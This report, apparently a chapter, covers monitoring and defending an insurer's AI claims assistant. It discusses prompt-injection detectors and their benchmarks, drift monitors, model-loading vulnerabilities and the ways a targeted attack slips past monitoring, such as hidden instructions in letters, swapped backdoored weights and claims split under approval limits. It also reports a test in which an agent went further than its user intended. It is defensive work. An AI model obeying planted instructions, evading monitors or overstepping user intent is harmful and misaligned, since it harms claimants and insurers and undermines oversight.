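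Identifying who wrote a message takes extra work even with everything turned on, because a conversation ID only groups messages together. The insurer's developers would have to add a customer number to each span, or put the same conversation ID in the sign-in log so that an analyst can match the log to the spans.

A document's ID is also a weak record of what it said, because someone may edit it later. An attacker with access to a shared file could plant an instruction, wait for the assistant to read it, and then delete it, so that an analyst who followed the ID would find a harmless page. The original text may survive in the recorded input if the application pasted it there, which is another reason to keep the full input.

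The model's name has a similar weakness. Under the conventions, a fine-tuned model should have a more specific name than its base model, so an analyst can tell the insurer's version from the public one. But if an intruder replaced the weights with a backdoored set and kept the name, the log would look the same. The insurer could make such a swap visible by recording a cryptographic hash of the weights each time the server loads them.

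The conventions are also still changing. They now have their own OpenTelemetry repository, and TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, wrote in August 2026 that they were still in development and that support varied between programming languages. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add separate rules for agents. Other tools use their own names for the same things. Arize's *OpenInference Semantic Conventions* describe a second vocabulary, which Arize's own product has to reconcile with OpenTelemetry's when it receives records. A forum post titled *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support* complains that a popular toolkit from Vercel stored prompts under another name, so monitoring tools needed a custom adapter to extract them.

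Inconsistent field names can hide an attack. Suppose an analyst writes a SIEM rule that searches OpenTelemetry's input field for suspicious instructions. If an application is built with a toolkit that uses a different field name, the rule finds nothing and raises no error, so the analyst sees the same empty result as on a day without attacks.

### Privacy and storage

An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* gives privacy and the size of the data as reasons for leaving the text out by default. OpenTelemetry adds that sending a lot of data to a monitoring system may slow the application down.

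For the insurer, privacy is probably the harder problem. Claimants' letters contain diagnoses, addresses and bank details. If the insurer copies every letter into the SIEM, everyone who can search the SIEM can read them, and a thief who breaks into it gets much of the claims data without having to break into the claims database. Sending the letters to an outside monitoring service may also breach the insurer's own privacy rules. As a compromise, the insurer could keep the full text in a separate store that few people can open, delete it after a fixed period, and send only an ID to the SIEM. A shorter period leaves less data to steal, but an investigator may learn about a backdoor only months after someone triggered it and still need the text.

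Storage can grow faster than the number of messages. OpenTelemetry's input field holds the whole chat history that the application sent to the model, and an agent usually resends its history at every step. If each step adds one message, a 20-step task stores 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages, counting repeats, instead of 20.

Two common ways to save space, shortening the text and keeping only a sample of the requests, can destroy evidence. If the software keeps only the beginning of a long letter, it loses any instruction hidden at the end. If the insurer keeps one request in a hundred at random and an attacker sends ten hostile letters, there is a 90% chance that it keeps none of them (0.99 to the power of 10 is about 0.90). It is better to choose which requests to keep after they have finished, because the software can then keep every request in which a lookup failed or the assistant changed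 a record.

### What a drift monitor can miss

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in the quality of its outputs. A common measure of change in the data is the population stability index (PSI). To compute it for the length of letters, the insurer's data scientist sorts the baseline letters into bins, from shortest to longest. For each bin, p is the share of baseline letters that fell into it and q is the share of recent letters that do. The index adds up one term per bin:

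PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

If nothing has changed, q equals p in every bin and the index is 0. Where they differ, q − p and the logarithm have the same sign, so every change adds to the total and changes in different bins can't cancel out. As a rule of thumb, teams often investigate a shift when the index reaches 0.1 and treat 0.25 as large.

Suppose the baseline letters are split evenly among ten bins. An attacker's letters make up 0.1% of the new total and all fall into one bin, while the ordinary letters remain evenly split. That bin's share rises to 0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.1009, and the share in each of the other nine falls to 0.0999.

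- The attacker's bin adds (0.1009 − 0.1) × ln(0.1009/0.1), or about 0.0000081.
- The other nine bins together add 9 × (0.0999 − 0.1) × ln(0.0999/0.1), or about 0.0000009.

The index is therefore about 0.000009, roughly 11,000 times smaller than 0.1. The attacker would have to send about one in every eight letters the insurer receives to raise the index to 0.1, and more than one in five to raise it to 0.25.

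Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because letters also vary by chance. When nothing has changed, the index averages roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of recent letters. With 10,000 letters a week and ten bins, that is 0.0009, or a hundred times the effect of the attack. A threshold low enough to detect the ten hostile letters would trigger an alert nearly every week.

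Smaller bins help, but not enough. Suppose the data scientist happens to measure a feature that distinguishes the hostile letters, such as the amount of white text on a white page, and only one letter in 100,000 normally has that much of it. Ten hostile letters out of 10,000 would raise that bin's share a hundredfold, but the index would still be only about 0.005. A plain count of such letters would work far better, because the insurer would expect about one every ten weeks and would now see ten in a week. But someone would have to know in advance to count hidden text, which means the insurer would be building a detector for a particular attack.

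A drift monitor can therefore work as designed and miss a targeted attack. It may also raise an alarm over something harmless, such as a surge in water-damage claims after a storm. It is still worth having, because it can detect a broken web form or an attacker who sends thousands of queries. In one case from the survey by Grosse and colleagues, job seekers flooded a recruitment system, which might well have triggered an alarm.

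Naveed and colleagues point out in their review that a stable distribution doesn't guarantee that a model is still correct, and no choice of bins can fix this. Fraudsters might learn to write letters that look just like honest ones, so that the inputs stay the same while the right answers change. Specialists call this concept drift. Only two of the 94 sources in the review monitor it, probably in part because doing so requires knowing the right answers.

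### How practitioners monitor their models

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work with machine learning systems. Of these, 63 were recruited through social media and LinkedIn, and 28 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer. Pakistan, Australia and the United States account for 78% of the sample according to the paper's results, but 85% according to its discussion of the survey's limits. None of the job titles listed is in security, so the survey describes monitoring by people who build and run models.

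Seventy per cent had encountered problems with a system in use. Of the problems they described, 38% concerned the quality of the model's output, 25% slow responses and 14% infrastructure, such as servers that couldn't cope with peak demand. Security and privacy problems, including poisoning, data leaks and stolen models, made up 11%. Nobody checked these reports, so some may describe ordinary failures.

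About 77% of the full sample monitored their systems: 47% used automated methods, 19% monitored by hand, 9% relied on complaints and comments from users, and 2% used a mixture. Monitoring by hand was common for generative AI, where participants struggled to find suitable automated tools. The insurer's assistant answers from retrieved documents, and one participant said that generic monitors don't work for such systems because a good answer looks different in every field.

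About three-quarters of the people who monitored their models had run into problems, compared with fewer than half of those who didn't. The survey doesn't show whether monitoring uncovers problems that others overlook or whether people start monitoring after something has gone wrong.

Only 34% of participants, about 31 people, answered the open question about difficulties, so these results are rough. Of the difficulties they named, 40% concerned continuing work and cost, including storing monitoring data, the time needed to learn new tools, and alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alerts because so many are false. Set-up, especially choosing metrics and thresholds, accounted for 31%, and connecting the monitor to existing systems accounted for 21%. When Naveed and colleagues asked what tools should do better, the most popular choice was setting up monitors automatically.

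Alert fatigue makes weak drift monitoring harder to fix, because a team that already ignores half its alerts gains little from a more sensitive threshold. Responses can also be slow. About 40% of participants said finding and fixing a problem took three days or more, which could be long enough for a false claim to go through.

The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues offers little evidence on how well monitoring tools work. It covers 37 academic sources and 57 others, most of which are websites for these tools. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and only nine report an evaluation in live use. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites. Some of these sites advertise thousands of customers, but that doesn't show how many problems their tools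 catch.

The review also counts how many sources mention each difficulty. Only seven mention trouble connecting monitoring tools to other systems. This probably understates the problem, because companies have little reason to advertise that their products are hard to install. Ten mention privacy. Thirty mention unclear responsibilities, teams that work separately or a lack of skills, just one fewer than mention the most common difficulty, tracing a fault to its source. Only ten sources offer help with ownership and skills, often through simpler dashboards or written guidance. These make a monitor easier to use, but they don't settle who has to act on what it shows.

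Naveed and colleagues recommend deciding who is responsible for each monitor, who investigates its alerts and who can approve a response. The insurer could test its arrangements by sending the assistant a few harmless letters with hidden instructions and seeing who notices. If the failed lookups appear on the data scientist's dashboard but no security analyst hears about them, the problem is how the insurer has divided the work, which a better monitor won't fix.

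## Detecting an attack on a running model

A drift monitor averages over all the requests in a period, so a few hostile ones barely change its reading. A detector built to find attacks instead examines a single request, the series of queries from one account, or an action that an agent is about to take. It usually computes a score and compares it with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless cases.

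### What each kind of detector examines

A prompt-injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of injections and of harmless text. It takes a piece of text, such as a claimant's letter or a document the assistant has just retrieved, and computes a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to be an injection. The application drops or reports any text that scores above a threshold, often 0.5. A classifier for evasion can work the same way, with altered and unaltered images as its training examples.

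These classifiers tend to fail when the text differs in form from their training examples. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a simulated banking task in which PIGuard, an open detector, gave the highest possible attack score, 1.00, to the message "Password updated." from the tool that changes passwords. A classifier that looks for instructions also can't help much when the attack contains none, as when a claimant carefully rewords an account of an accident in an ordinary-looking letter.

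Detectors of model extraction and repeated probing examine the queries an account has sent over time. In the general form that *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes, a function turns the series of queries and the model's responses into a number, and the service treats the series as malicious if it crosses a threshold. The methods differ mainly in the function. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a batch of queries with a pool of ordinary ones. Its tests include batches in which only 5% of the queries belong to an attack, because attackers can also send ordinary queries.

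In repeated probing, an attacker sends many slightly different versions of one input to see how the answer changes. A detector that looks only for near-duplicate inputs also flags harmless users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also tracks the model's confidence in each possible answer, which changes during an attack in a way it doesn't during ordinary use. On a mix of harmless and hostile queries, the method detected all the attacks with a false-positive rate of 6%, compared with 42% for earlier methods. If the 6% rate held for the insurer's customers, the detector would still wrongly flag 600 out of every 10,000.

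Both methods work only if the attacker's queries reach the service and can be linked to one another. They miss an attacker who spreads queries across many accounts, or a claimant who practises on a private copy of the insurer's base model and then sends a single letter.

The third kind of detector checks an agent's actions. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check in which a second language model compares the agent's proposed tool call with the user's goal and returns its confidence that the two don't match. If this confidence reaches the threshold (0.7 in OpenAI's example), the application stops the call. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent also tries to wire money, the check should stop the transfer. After a permitted call, the same check looks for unrelated data in the tool's output.

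This check doesn't work if the attack and the task lead to the same action. The insurer's assistant recommends which claims to pay, so when a hidden instruction makes it recommend a false claim, the tool call looks just like the one for an honest claim. The check is also slow. OpenAI reports a median of about 1.5 seconds per check with its default model, so an agent that makes 20 tool calls, with a check before and after each, could spend a minute waiting.

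### A million requests and a hundred attacks

Most of a detector's alerts can be false alarms even if it catches 95% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%. If a service receives one million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks, such a detector would flag about 95 attacks and 10,000 legitimate requests each day.

- True alerts: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alerts: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- Precision (the share of alerts that are correct): 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.9%

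An analyst would have to go through about 106 alerts to find one attack. Catching every attack instead of 95% would raise precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, to only 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would help more, but it would still leave about 1,000 false alerts and a precision of 8.7%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless request in 10,500.

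Two analysts who each work eight hours and spend five minutes on an alert can check 192 alerts a day. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector produces more than 10,000 alerts a day, and if the analysts pick at random, they will find about two of the 95 attacks it flagged. At 0.1%, they will find about 17. The service could block flagged requests automatically, but at the 1% rate it would also block nearly 10,000 harmless requests every day.

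Agents make false alarms more likely because one task can involve many checks. If an agent reads 20 harmless documents and the detector wrongly flags 1% of such documents, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

A small service can tolerate low precision. If the insurer receives 10,000 letters a week and ten are hostile, the same detector (which catches 95% of hostile letters and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones) produces about 100 false alerts and nine or ten true ones. Precision is still only 8.7%, but one person can check all the alerts in about nine hours. A small team should therefore estimate how many false alerts it will get each day before it buys a detector.

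A second check on flagged actions can leave fewer alerts to review, although it will also discard some real attacks. Anthropic uses two stages to check the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to gu-log (2026), a site that repeats Anthropic's published figures, adding the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It also raised missed attacks from 1.8% to 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. For most teams, the reduction in false alarms is probably worth the increase in missed attacks.

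### What tests of guardrails have found

Vendors usually test their detectors on data with a far higher share of attacks than real traffic. OpenAI reports that its default model detects 98.6% of bad actions at a false-positive rate of 1%, on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contain a bad action. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 99% on that mix but would fall to about 1% with 100 attacks in a million requests. The test is also too small to measure a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%, at which 500 harmless conversations would produce an average of half a false alarm.

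OpenAI's results also show why a single overall score can mislead. The smallest GPT-4.1 model gave a bad conversation a higher score than a harmless one about 94% of the time, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it detected none of the bad conversations.

Liu's October 2026 preprint reports the most informative independent test of detectors for agents. It covers 15 publicly downloadable detectors, some of which require accepting a licence, and uses three sets of test material. AgentDojo simulates office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, τ-bench simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline, and BIPIA contains emails, tables and programming answers, some with planted instructions. For AgentDojo and τ-bench, Liu replayed the correct tool calls without a language model to ensure the tool outputs were harmless, then repeated the calls with instructions planted in the data.

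The table gives results for six of the detectors. The detection rates are measured at a false-positive rate of 1%. The last column instead uses each detector's default threshold and counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs.

| Detector | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
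| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% |

PIGuard is the best of the 15 on BIPIA and nearly the worst on AgentDojo. Mozilla.ai's 2025 comparison of nine open guardrails, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, used BIPIA's emails and tables and found PIGuard effective. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. Those inputs did not include the attacks in Liu's test, but the attacks came from the same source and were embedded in the same kinds of text.

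Training on the wording of an attack didn't seem to help PIGuard detect it. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. It detected 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing one of the other nine. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five relevant datasets. So the insurer should probably prefer a detector trained on text similar to what its assistant reads, and test it on the insurer's own letters.

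*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) offers an explanation for such results. Using only a language model's internal activity, Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, could identify which of 18 datasets a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. Many of these datasets are entirely harmless or entirely hostile, so a detector can score well by learning, for example, that anything formatted like an old company email is safe. When Fomin left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, the overall score (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.996 to 0.912. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a similar drop in a test of ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. The best model classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly, but every model did substantially worse on prompts that weren't in public benchmarks.

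Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often than the attacks in fixed test sets, so these detection rates are best read as upper limits.

False positives are a particular problem with text about security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that did almost perfectly on ordinary test data but flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts on subjects such as security and system instructions. In the training run they examined most closely, nearly all the harmless prompts it flagged scored 0.9 or more, so raising the threshold would not have solved the problem. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found that cloud platforms' guardrails often flagged harmless requests to review code. Insurance letters could also trigger false positives, because a claimant may well write "please disregard my previous letter".

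Tests of the same product can produce very different results. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* ranks LLM Guard, an open-source tool, among the two best. In *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, LLM Guard marked every prompt as harmless at its default settings. On a test set designed to be hard in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), it detected none of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.3% of them at a rate of 5%.

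The gap is just as wide for the big cloud providers. Wavestone found that the guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and Google each blocked between 95% and 97% of the attack prompts from an automated testing tool. *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, a leaderboard from the vendor GuardionAI, gives detection rates of 5.7% for Amazon, 27.9% for Microsoft and 10.7% for Google, with false-positive rates of 0.3%, 2.4% and 4.7%. GuardionAI benefits from low scores for its competitors. Both sets of figures could still be accurate, because Wavestone's prompts mostly tried to obtain harmful content or private data, while the leaderboard tests prompt injection in several languages. GuardionAI's own product ranks first, detecting 84.6% of attacks, but it also flags 16.3% of harmless prompts, which would be about 163,000 a day in the example above.

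Vendors claim false-positive rates much lower than most of these results. Lakera, which sells a prompt-injection filter, advertises 0.16% on its product page. Elsewhere it claims 0.1–0.2% after tuning the detector to a customer's data, and Lakera's *The leading security platform to secure your AI future* claims 0.01% in production. At a million requests a day, 0.16% means about 1,600 false alerts and 0.01% means 100. The figures may describe different versions or customers, but a buyer can't tell which rate to expect. A rate measured in production also depends on someone checking enough flagged requests to know which were harmless.

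Independent testers often can't determine how well AI security products work. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* identified 13 products but tested only seven, because owners of proprietary ones declined to take part. F5, which sells AI security controls, acknowledges in *Setting the standard* that the industry has no broadly accepted standard for testing them. The testing firm NSS Labs has published evaluation guidance that it developed with F5, Amazon and Microsoft.

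There is less independent evidence on detectors that check agents' actions. Anthropic's pipeline missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user intended. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test of 253 actions, in which the pipeline missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 19.8% of the others. The testers placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so the results reflect borderline cases more than everyday use. Both tests concern an agent that oversteps by itself, which isn't quite the same as an agent under attack.

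### Why detection rules are hard to share

In ordinary security, a company that discovers an attack can publish a Sigma rule, a product-neutral description of the log entries the attack leaves. Another company converts the rule into a query for its own SIEM, such as Splunk or ELK. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) describes a system that writes Sigma rules from published threat reports and checks whether each converts properly. Companies can share these rules because their servers record a new process in much the same way.

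A Sigma rule could already describe a rejected database lookup by the insurer's assistant, but another insurer may log the lookup under a different name or not at all. OpenTelemetry's shared field names are a step towards solving this, so Sigma rules written for those fields may be the most promising basis for a common format.

Agreed names wouldn't solve the harder problem of what to put in the rule. Fixed phrases are easy to share but work badly. Shire and Kim wrote a set of keyword rules that caught only 3.5% of attacks in the main test data and flagged 22.9% of their harmless security-related prompts. Rules about behaviour work better but depend on the organisation. "The assistant opened more than one claimant's file" is a good warning sign at the insurer but meaningless at a hospital. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) gives the need for environment-specific baselines as one reason detection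 takes specialised engineering. Sophos sells security products, but Lakera's tuning for each customer suggests the same need.

Organisations can also share a trained classifier instead of a rule, as the developers of the detectors in Liu's test did. Liu found that a detector with few false positives on one agent benchmark usually had few on the other, but its detection rate on one only weakly predicted its rate on the other. The insurer would still need its own test letters, and it can't easily swap these with competitors because real letters contain medical and bank details.

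Claude Code comes with more than 20 default rules against actions such as destroying data or weakening security settings, and each organisation adds a description of which websites, code repositories and storage it trusts. Other products could also combine a shared list of dangerous actions with a list of what is normal for each organisation.

### Limiting what the model can reach

Limits on access work even if nobody recognises the attack. One example is the rule that the assistant's database account can open only the current claimant's file. However, this rule also prevents the assistant from noticing that the same repair shop sent the same photograph with six other claims. The insurer could run that comparison in a separate program that never reads the letters, but somebody would have to build and maintain it.

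Another option is to ask a person to approve each action, but Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that people get tired and stop reading what they approve. Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access, is safe but takes upkeep because someone has to configure each new capability. Anthropic offers its classifier as a convenient compromise, although it misses some harmful actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says the classifier became the standard setting on several paid plans in August 2026.

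A more thorough design, CaMeL, keeps untrusted text away from the component that plans the agent's actions. At the insurer, the planner would receive only the request to assess a claim, and would decide in advance to read the letter, open the policy and write a recommendation, so nothing in the letter could add a step. But if an honest claimant's letter mentioned that the police report was in an earlier file, the assistant couldn't fetch it unless the plan already allowed for that.

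CaMeL also costs more to run because it uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports an average of 13,463 input tokens with CaMeL and 3,764 without a defence, a ratio of about 3.6. Average output rises about sixfold, from 303 tokens to 1,843. The medians only about double, so a small number of tasks probably account for much of the increase.

Detection also makes a system less useful. In Meta's own test of its guardrails on AgentDojo, reported in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), a check on the agent's actions cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 47.7% to 43.1%. A detector reduces usefulness somewhat and still lets some attacks through, whereas an access limit reliably prevents whatever it covers.

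Limiting what an insurer's AI assistant can access doesn't protect its judgement of claims. A fraudster can still write a letter that persuades it to recommend a payment, because reading letters and recommending payments are both part of its job. The insurer could require a claims handler to approve any payment above a limit such as £1,000, but fraudsters could then send several claims for £900 each. A lower limit would reduce their gains but give the handlers more letters to read.

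## Why loading a model file can run code

Detectors and access limits protect an assistant that is already running. A malicious file can do damage earlier, while the insurer's server is loading the model. Whether this can happen depends on the file's format and how the insurer's software loads it.

### A file of instructions

In a computer's memory, a trained model is a set of connected objects, such as layers and the arrays of numbers (tensors) that hold their weights. Serialisation turns these objects into a sequence of bytes to store or send, and deserialisation rebuilds the objects from the bytes. Most people who build models use the programming language Python, whose built-in serialisation tool, pickle, can save almost any Python object.

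A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Suppose the insurer downloads a model that recognises damage in photographs of cars. Python works through the file from start to finish, and the instructions amount to something like this:

1. Find the class (the template for a kind of object) that defines a layer.
2. Create an empty layer from it.
3. Call a function that turns the next block of bytes into a tensor.
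4. Store the tensor in the layer as its weights.

The danger comes from instructions like the third. Some objects can't be rebuilt by copying values alone, so pickle lets a class specify a function for Python to call during loading. The file stores only the function's name, as Python's *pickle* documentation explains, so the function's code must already be on the computer that loads the file. This offers little protection, because Python itself includes functions that run operating-system commands, and an attacker can write a file that names one of them. The documentation warns never to load a pickle from an untrusted source.

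Python calls the function as soon as it reaches the instruction, so checking the model after it has loaded is too late. The function has the permissions of the account that loads the file, which at the insurer might include access to the claims database. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that malicious pickle files on Hugging Face have collected information about victims' systems, stolen login credentials and given attackers remote control. Such files seem to be rare. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites a project that monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models.

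### Code or data, whole models or weights

Pickle is a code-based format, because it stores code objects and the instructions for rebuilding them. A data-based format describes the model in a fixed structure. One example is JSON, a text format for names, numbers and lists. Reading a JSON file doesn't run anything by itself, but a data-based format can still be dangerous, because the loading program may use the data to decide which code to run. For instance, if an entry gives a layer's type, the program has to find the code for that type and call it. SavedModel, a format in Google's machine-learning framework TensorFlow, stores a model as a graph of operations, and its developers describe it as insecure for models from untrusted sources.

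Formats also differ in how much of the model they hold. A file with the whole model loads with a single command. A file with only the weights contains numbers, so the user needs separate code that defines the layers and how they connect. That code often comes from a well-known library, but it can also come from the stranger who published the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a setting, trust_remote_code, that lets Python code from the model's repository run during loading. If the insurer turns this setting on, an attacker can publish harmless weights and put malicious code in the same repository.

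The table compares six ways to store or load a model. Most entries follow the comparison by Digregorio and colleagues, who left out safetensors because it is a third-party library.

| Method | What it restricts | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| pickle | Nothing | Nothing for the publisher; the user has to trust the file completely |
| PyTorch's weights_only | Allows only the functions and classes needed to rebuild tensors and some simple types | Files that hold a whole model fail to load; the user must allow other classes by hand |
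| Keras's safe_mode | Blocks layers that contain stored Python code; newer versions also limit which code a file can refer to | Models with custom code need extra set-up |
| Skops (for scikit-learn models) | Loads only types on a trusted list, plus any the user approves | The user has to review unfamiliar type names |
| ONNX | Limits the model to a set of predefined operations | Many scikit-learn models don't convert; the result suits use better than further training |
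| safetensors | Holds only tensors and a JSON header that describes them | The model's code must come from elsewhere; conversion can cause errors |

Safetensors has the simplest protection, because the file has no place for instructions. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes the layout as a JSON header followed by the raw numbers. Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have reviewed the format and that people generally consider it secure. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) agrees that safetensors prevents code execution, but focuses on the separate code that publishers ship alongside their models, which can still run when the model loads.

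PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, still uses pickle, but since version 2.6 its standard loading function has restricted pickle by default through a setting called weights_only. Kellas and colleagues analysed 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that had models only in pickle format. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function or class that weights_only doesn't allow. The default should therefore work for most of these repositories, but the 219 exceptions were downloaded 79.6 million times in a single month.

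A user who gets an error can allow the missing classes one at a time or turn off the weights_only protection, which is quicker. When the default changed, *BC-Breaking Change*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, told users to turn it off for files that hold a whole model. Some libraries turn it off for their users. Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a text-processing library, does so because its own models wouldn't load otherwise.

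Bandit, an ordinary code checker, has a check called *B614* that flags unsafe calls to PyTorch's loading function and suggests weights_only or safetensors instead. But Bandit checks only the code the insurer gives it, so it would probably miss a library that disables the protection internally.

Kellas and colleagues propose a more flexible restriction. Their tool, PickleBall, analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, then allows only those. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones. However, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rejected models included 36 of the 51 YOLO models in the test. YOLO models recognise objects in images, so the insurer might well want one for its photographs of cars.

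### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Keras and Skops are both advertised as safer than pickle for loading a whole model. Keras is a framework for building neural networks, and Skops is a Hugging Face library for saving scikit-learn models. Both describe the model in JSON. Digregorio and colleagues studied both codebases by hand and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, all of which let an attacker run any code through a model file. The flaws received seven CVE identifiers. Before that, Keras's current file format and its safe_mode setting had no CVEs, and Skops had only one.

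| CVE | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 (Keras) | Keras accepted an ordinary Python function where it should have insisted on a layer | Version 3.9 imports code only from a list of trusted modules |
| CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 (Keras) | The trusted modules contained functions that an attacker could misuse | Keras accepts only the kinds of object it expects in a saved model, and blocks several internal functions |
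| CVE-2025-9905 (Keras) | Keras ignored safe_mode, without a warning, for files in the older HDF5 format | Version 3.11.3 applies safe_mode to those files too |
| CVE-2025-54413 (Skops) | Skops checked an object's declared type but not which part of the object it went on to use | Version 0.12.0 compares the declared type with the real one and shows the user the part in question |
| CVE-2025-54412 (Skops) | Skops checked a function's full name but used only part of it | Version 0.12.0 requires the rest of the name to be correct |
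| CVE-2025-54886 (Skops) | While preparing a model's description page, Skops could load a file with a pickle-based tool without a warning | Version 0.13.0 does this only if the user allows it |

In the first two Skops flaws, the check and the loader used different parts of the file, so the loader could use something the check hadn't approved. The first two Keras flaws were similar, because Keras didn't properly check what the code named in the file would do. The second Keras flaw bypassed the fix for the first, because an attacker can misuse some functions even when they come from a trusted module.

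The other two flaws involved old formats. Keras and Skops had both added protection to their new formats but still accepted older ones, so an attacker could supply an old file and the user would have seen no difference. In Keras, setting safe_mode to "true" did not protect a user who loaded an old file.

Digregorio and colleagues reported this flaw to Google's open-source security team, which coordinates such reports for Keras. The team marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and wrote that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" any more. A security boundary is a barrier that a supplier commits to defending, so any way past it counts as a vulnerability to fix. The team added that it did not speak for the Keras developers, who might disagree. The developers did disagree, and they fixed the flaw.

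The insurer should still take Google's statement seriously. Keras's developers may keep fixing safe_mode, but the team that handles reports of its flaws thinks a truly safe mode isn't possible for this kind of loading in Python. The team told the researchers that "models are code", and that loading an untrusted model is like running an untrusted program.

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that users shouldn't rely on any file format to guarantee security. This is right for formats that rebuild a whole model, but perhaps too broad for others. Keras and Skops had to turn text into working code objects, and the flaws arose in that step. Safetensors, which the study didn't test, doesn't have that step. The study also shows that the flaws could be exploited, but not that anyone had exploited them. Hugging Face's scanners did, however, label two of the test files "Safe".

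The fixes protect only people who install them. Keras 3.9.0, which fixed the first flaw, was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release in March 2025. The next two most downloaded versions were from 2023, with about 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. Many downloads come from automated systems, so the counts don't measure how many people were at risk, but they suggest that organisations are slow to upgrade.

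### How much people trust a safe setting

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people about loading shared models, without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 62 participants, 53 had loaded or shared a model, and the results cover only those people. Most worked in machine learning or AI, and nine named cybersecurity as their main field. Participants looked at four short scripts, rated their comfort with running each from 1 to 10, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

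| Script | Average comfort | People worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe_mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Four of the eight participants who still worried with safe_mode on were the cybersecurity specialists. Of the 44 participants from other fields, 40 did not mention code execution as a concern.

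The names of the settings may explain part of this. With either protection off, a malicious file can run any code, yet people were noticeably less comfortable with the Keras script. "Safe mode = false" is an obvious warning, while "weights only = false" sounds like a technical detail. With the protections on, people preferred the one called "safe", despite the flaws described above. Another, more sensible explanation for that preference is that the researchers told participants that weights_only requires separate code for the model, which can be a risk of its own.

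The survey is small and recruited participants through social media and professional contacts, so the researchers call its results indicative rather than representative. A statistical test suggests the rise in comfort with safe_mode wasn't due to chance, but the test can't correct for who took part. Participants also saw the same script with the setting on and off, which may have drawn their attention to it. Some of the extra comfort was justified, because safe_mode does block the simplest attack on Keras's current format. The survey measured what people said about a script, which may not match what they do when a model they need fails to load.

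### Why pickle files persist

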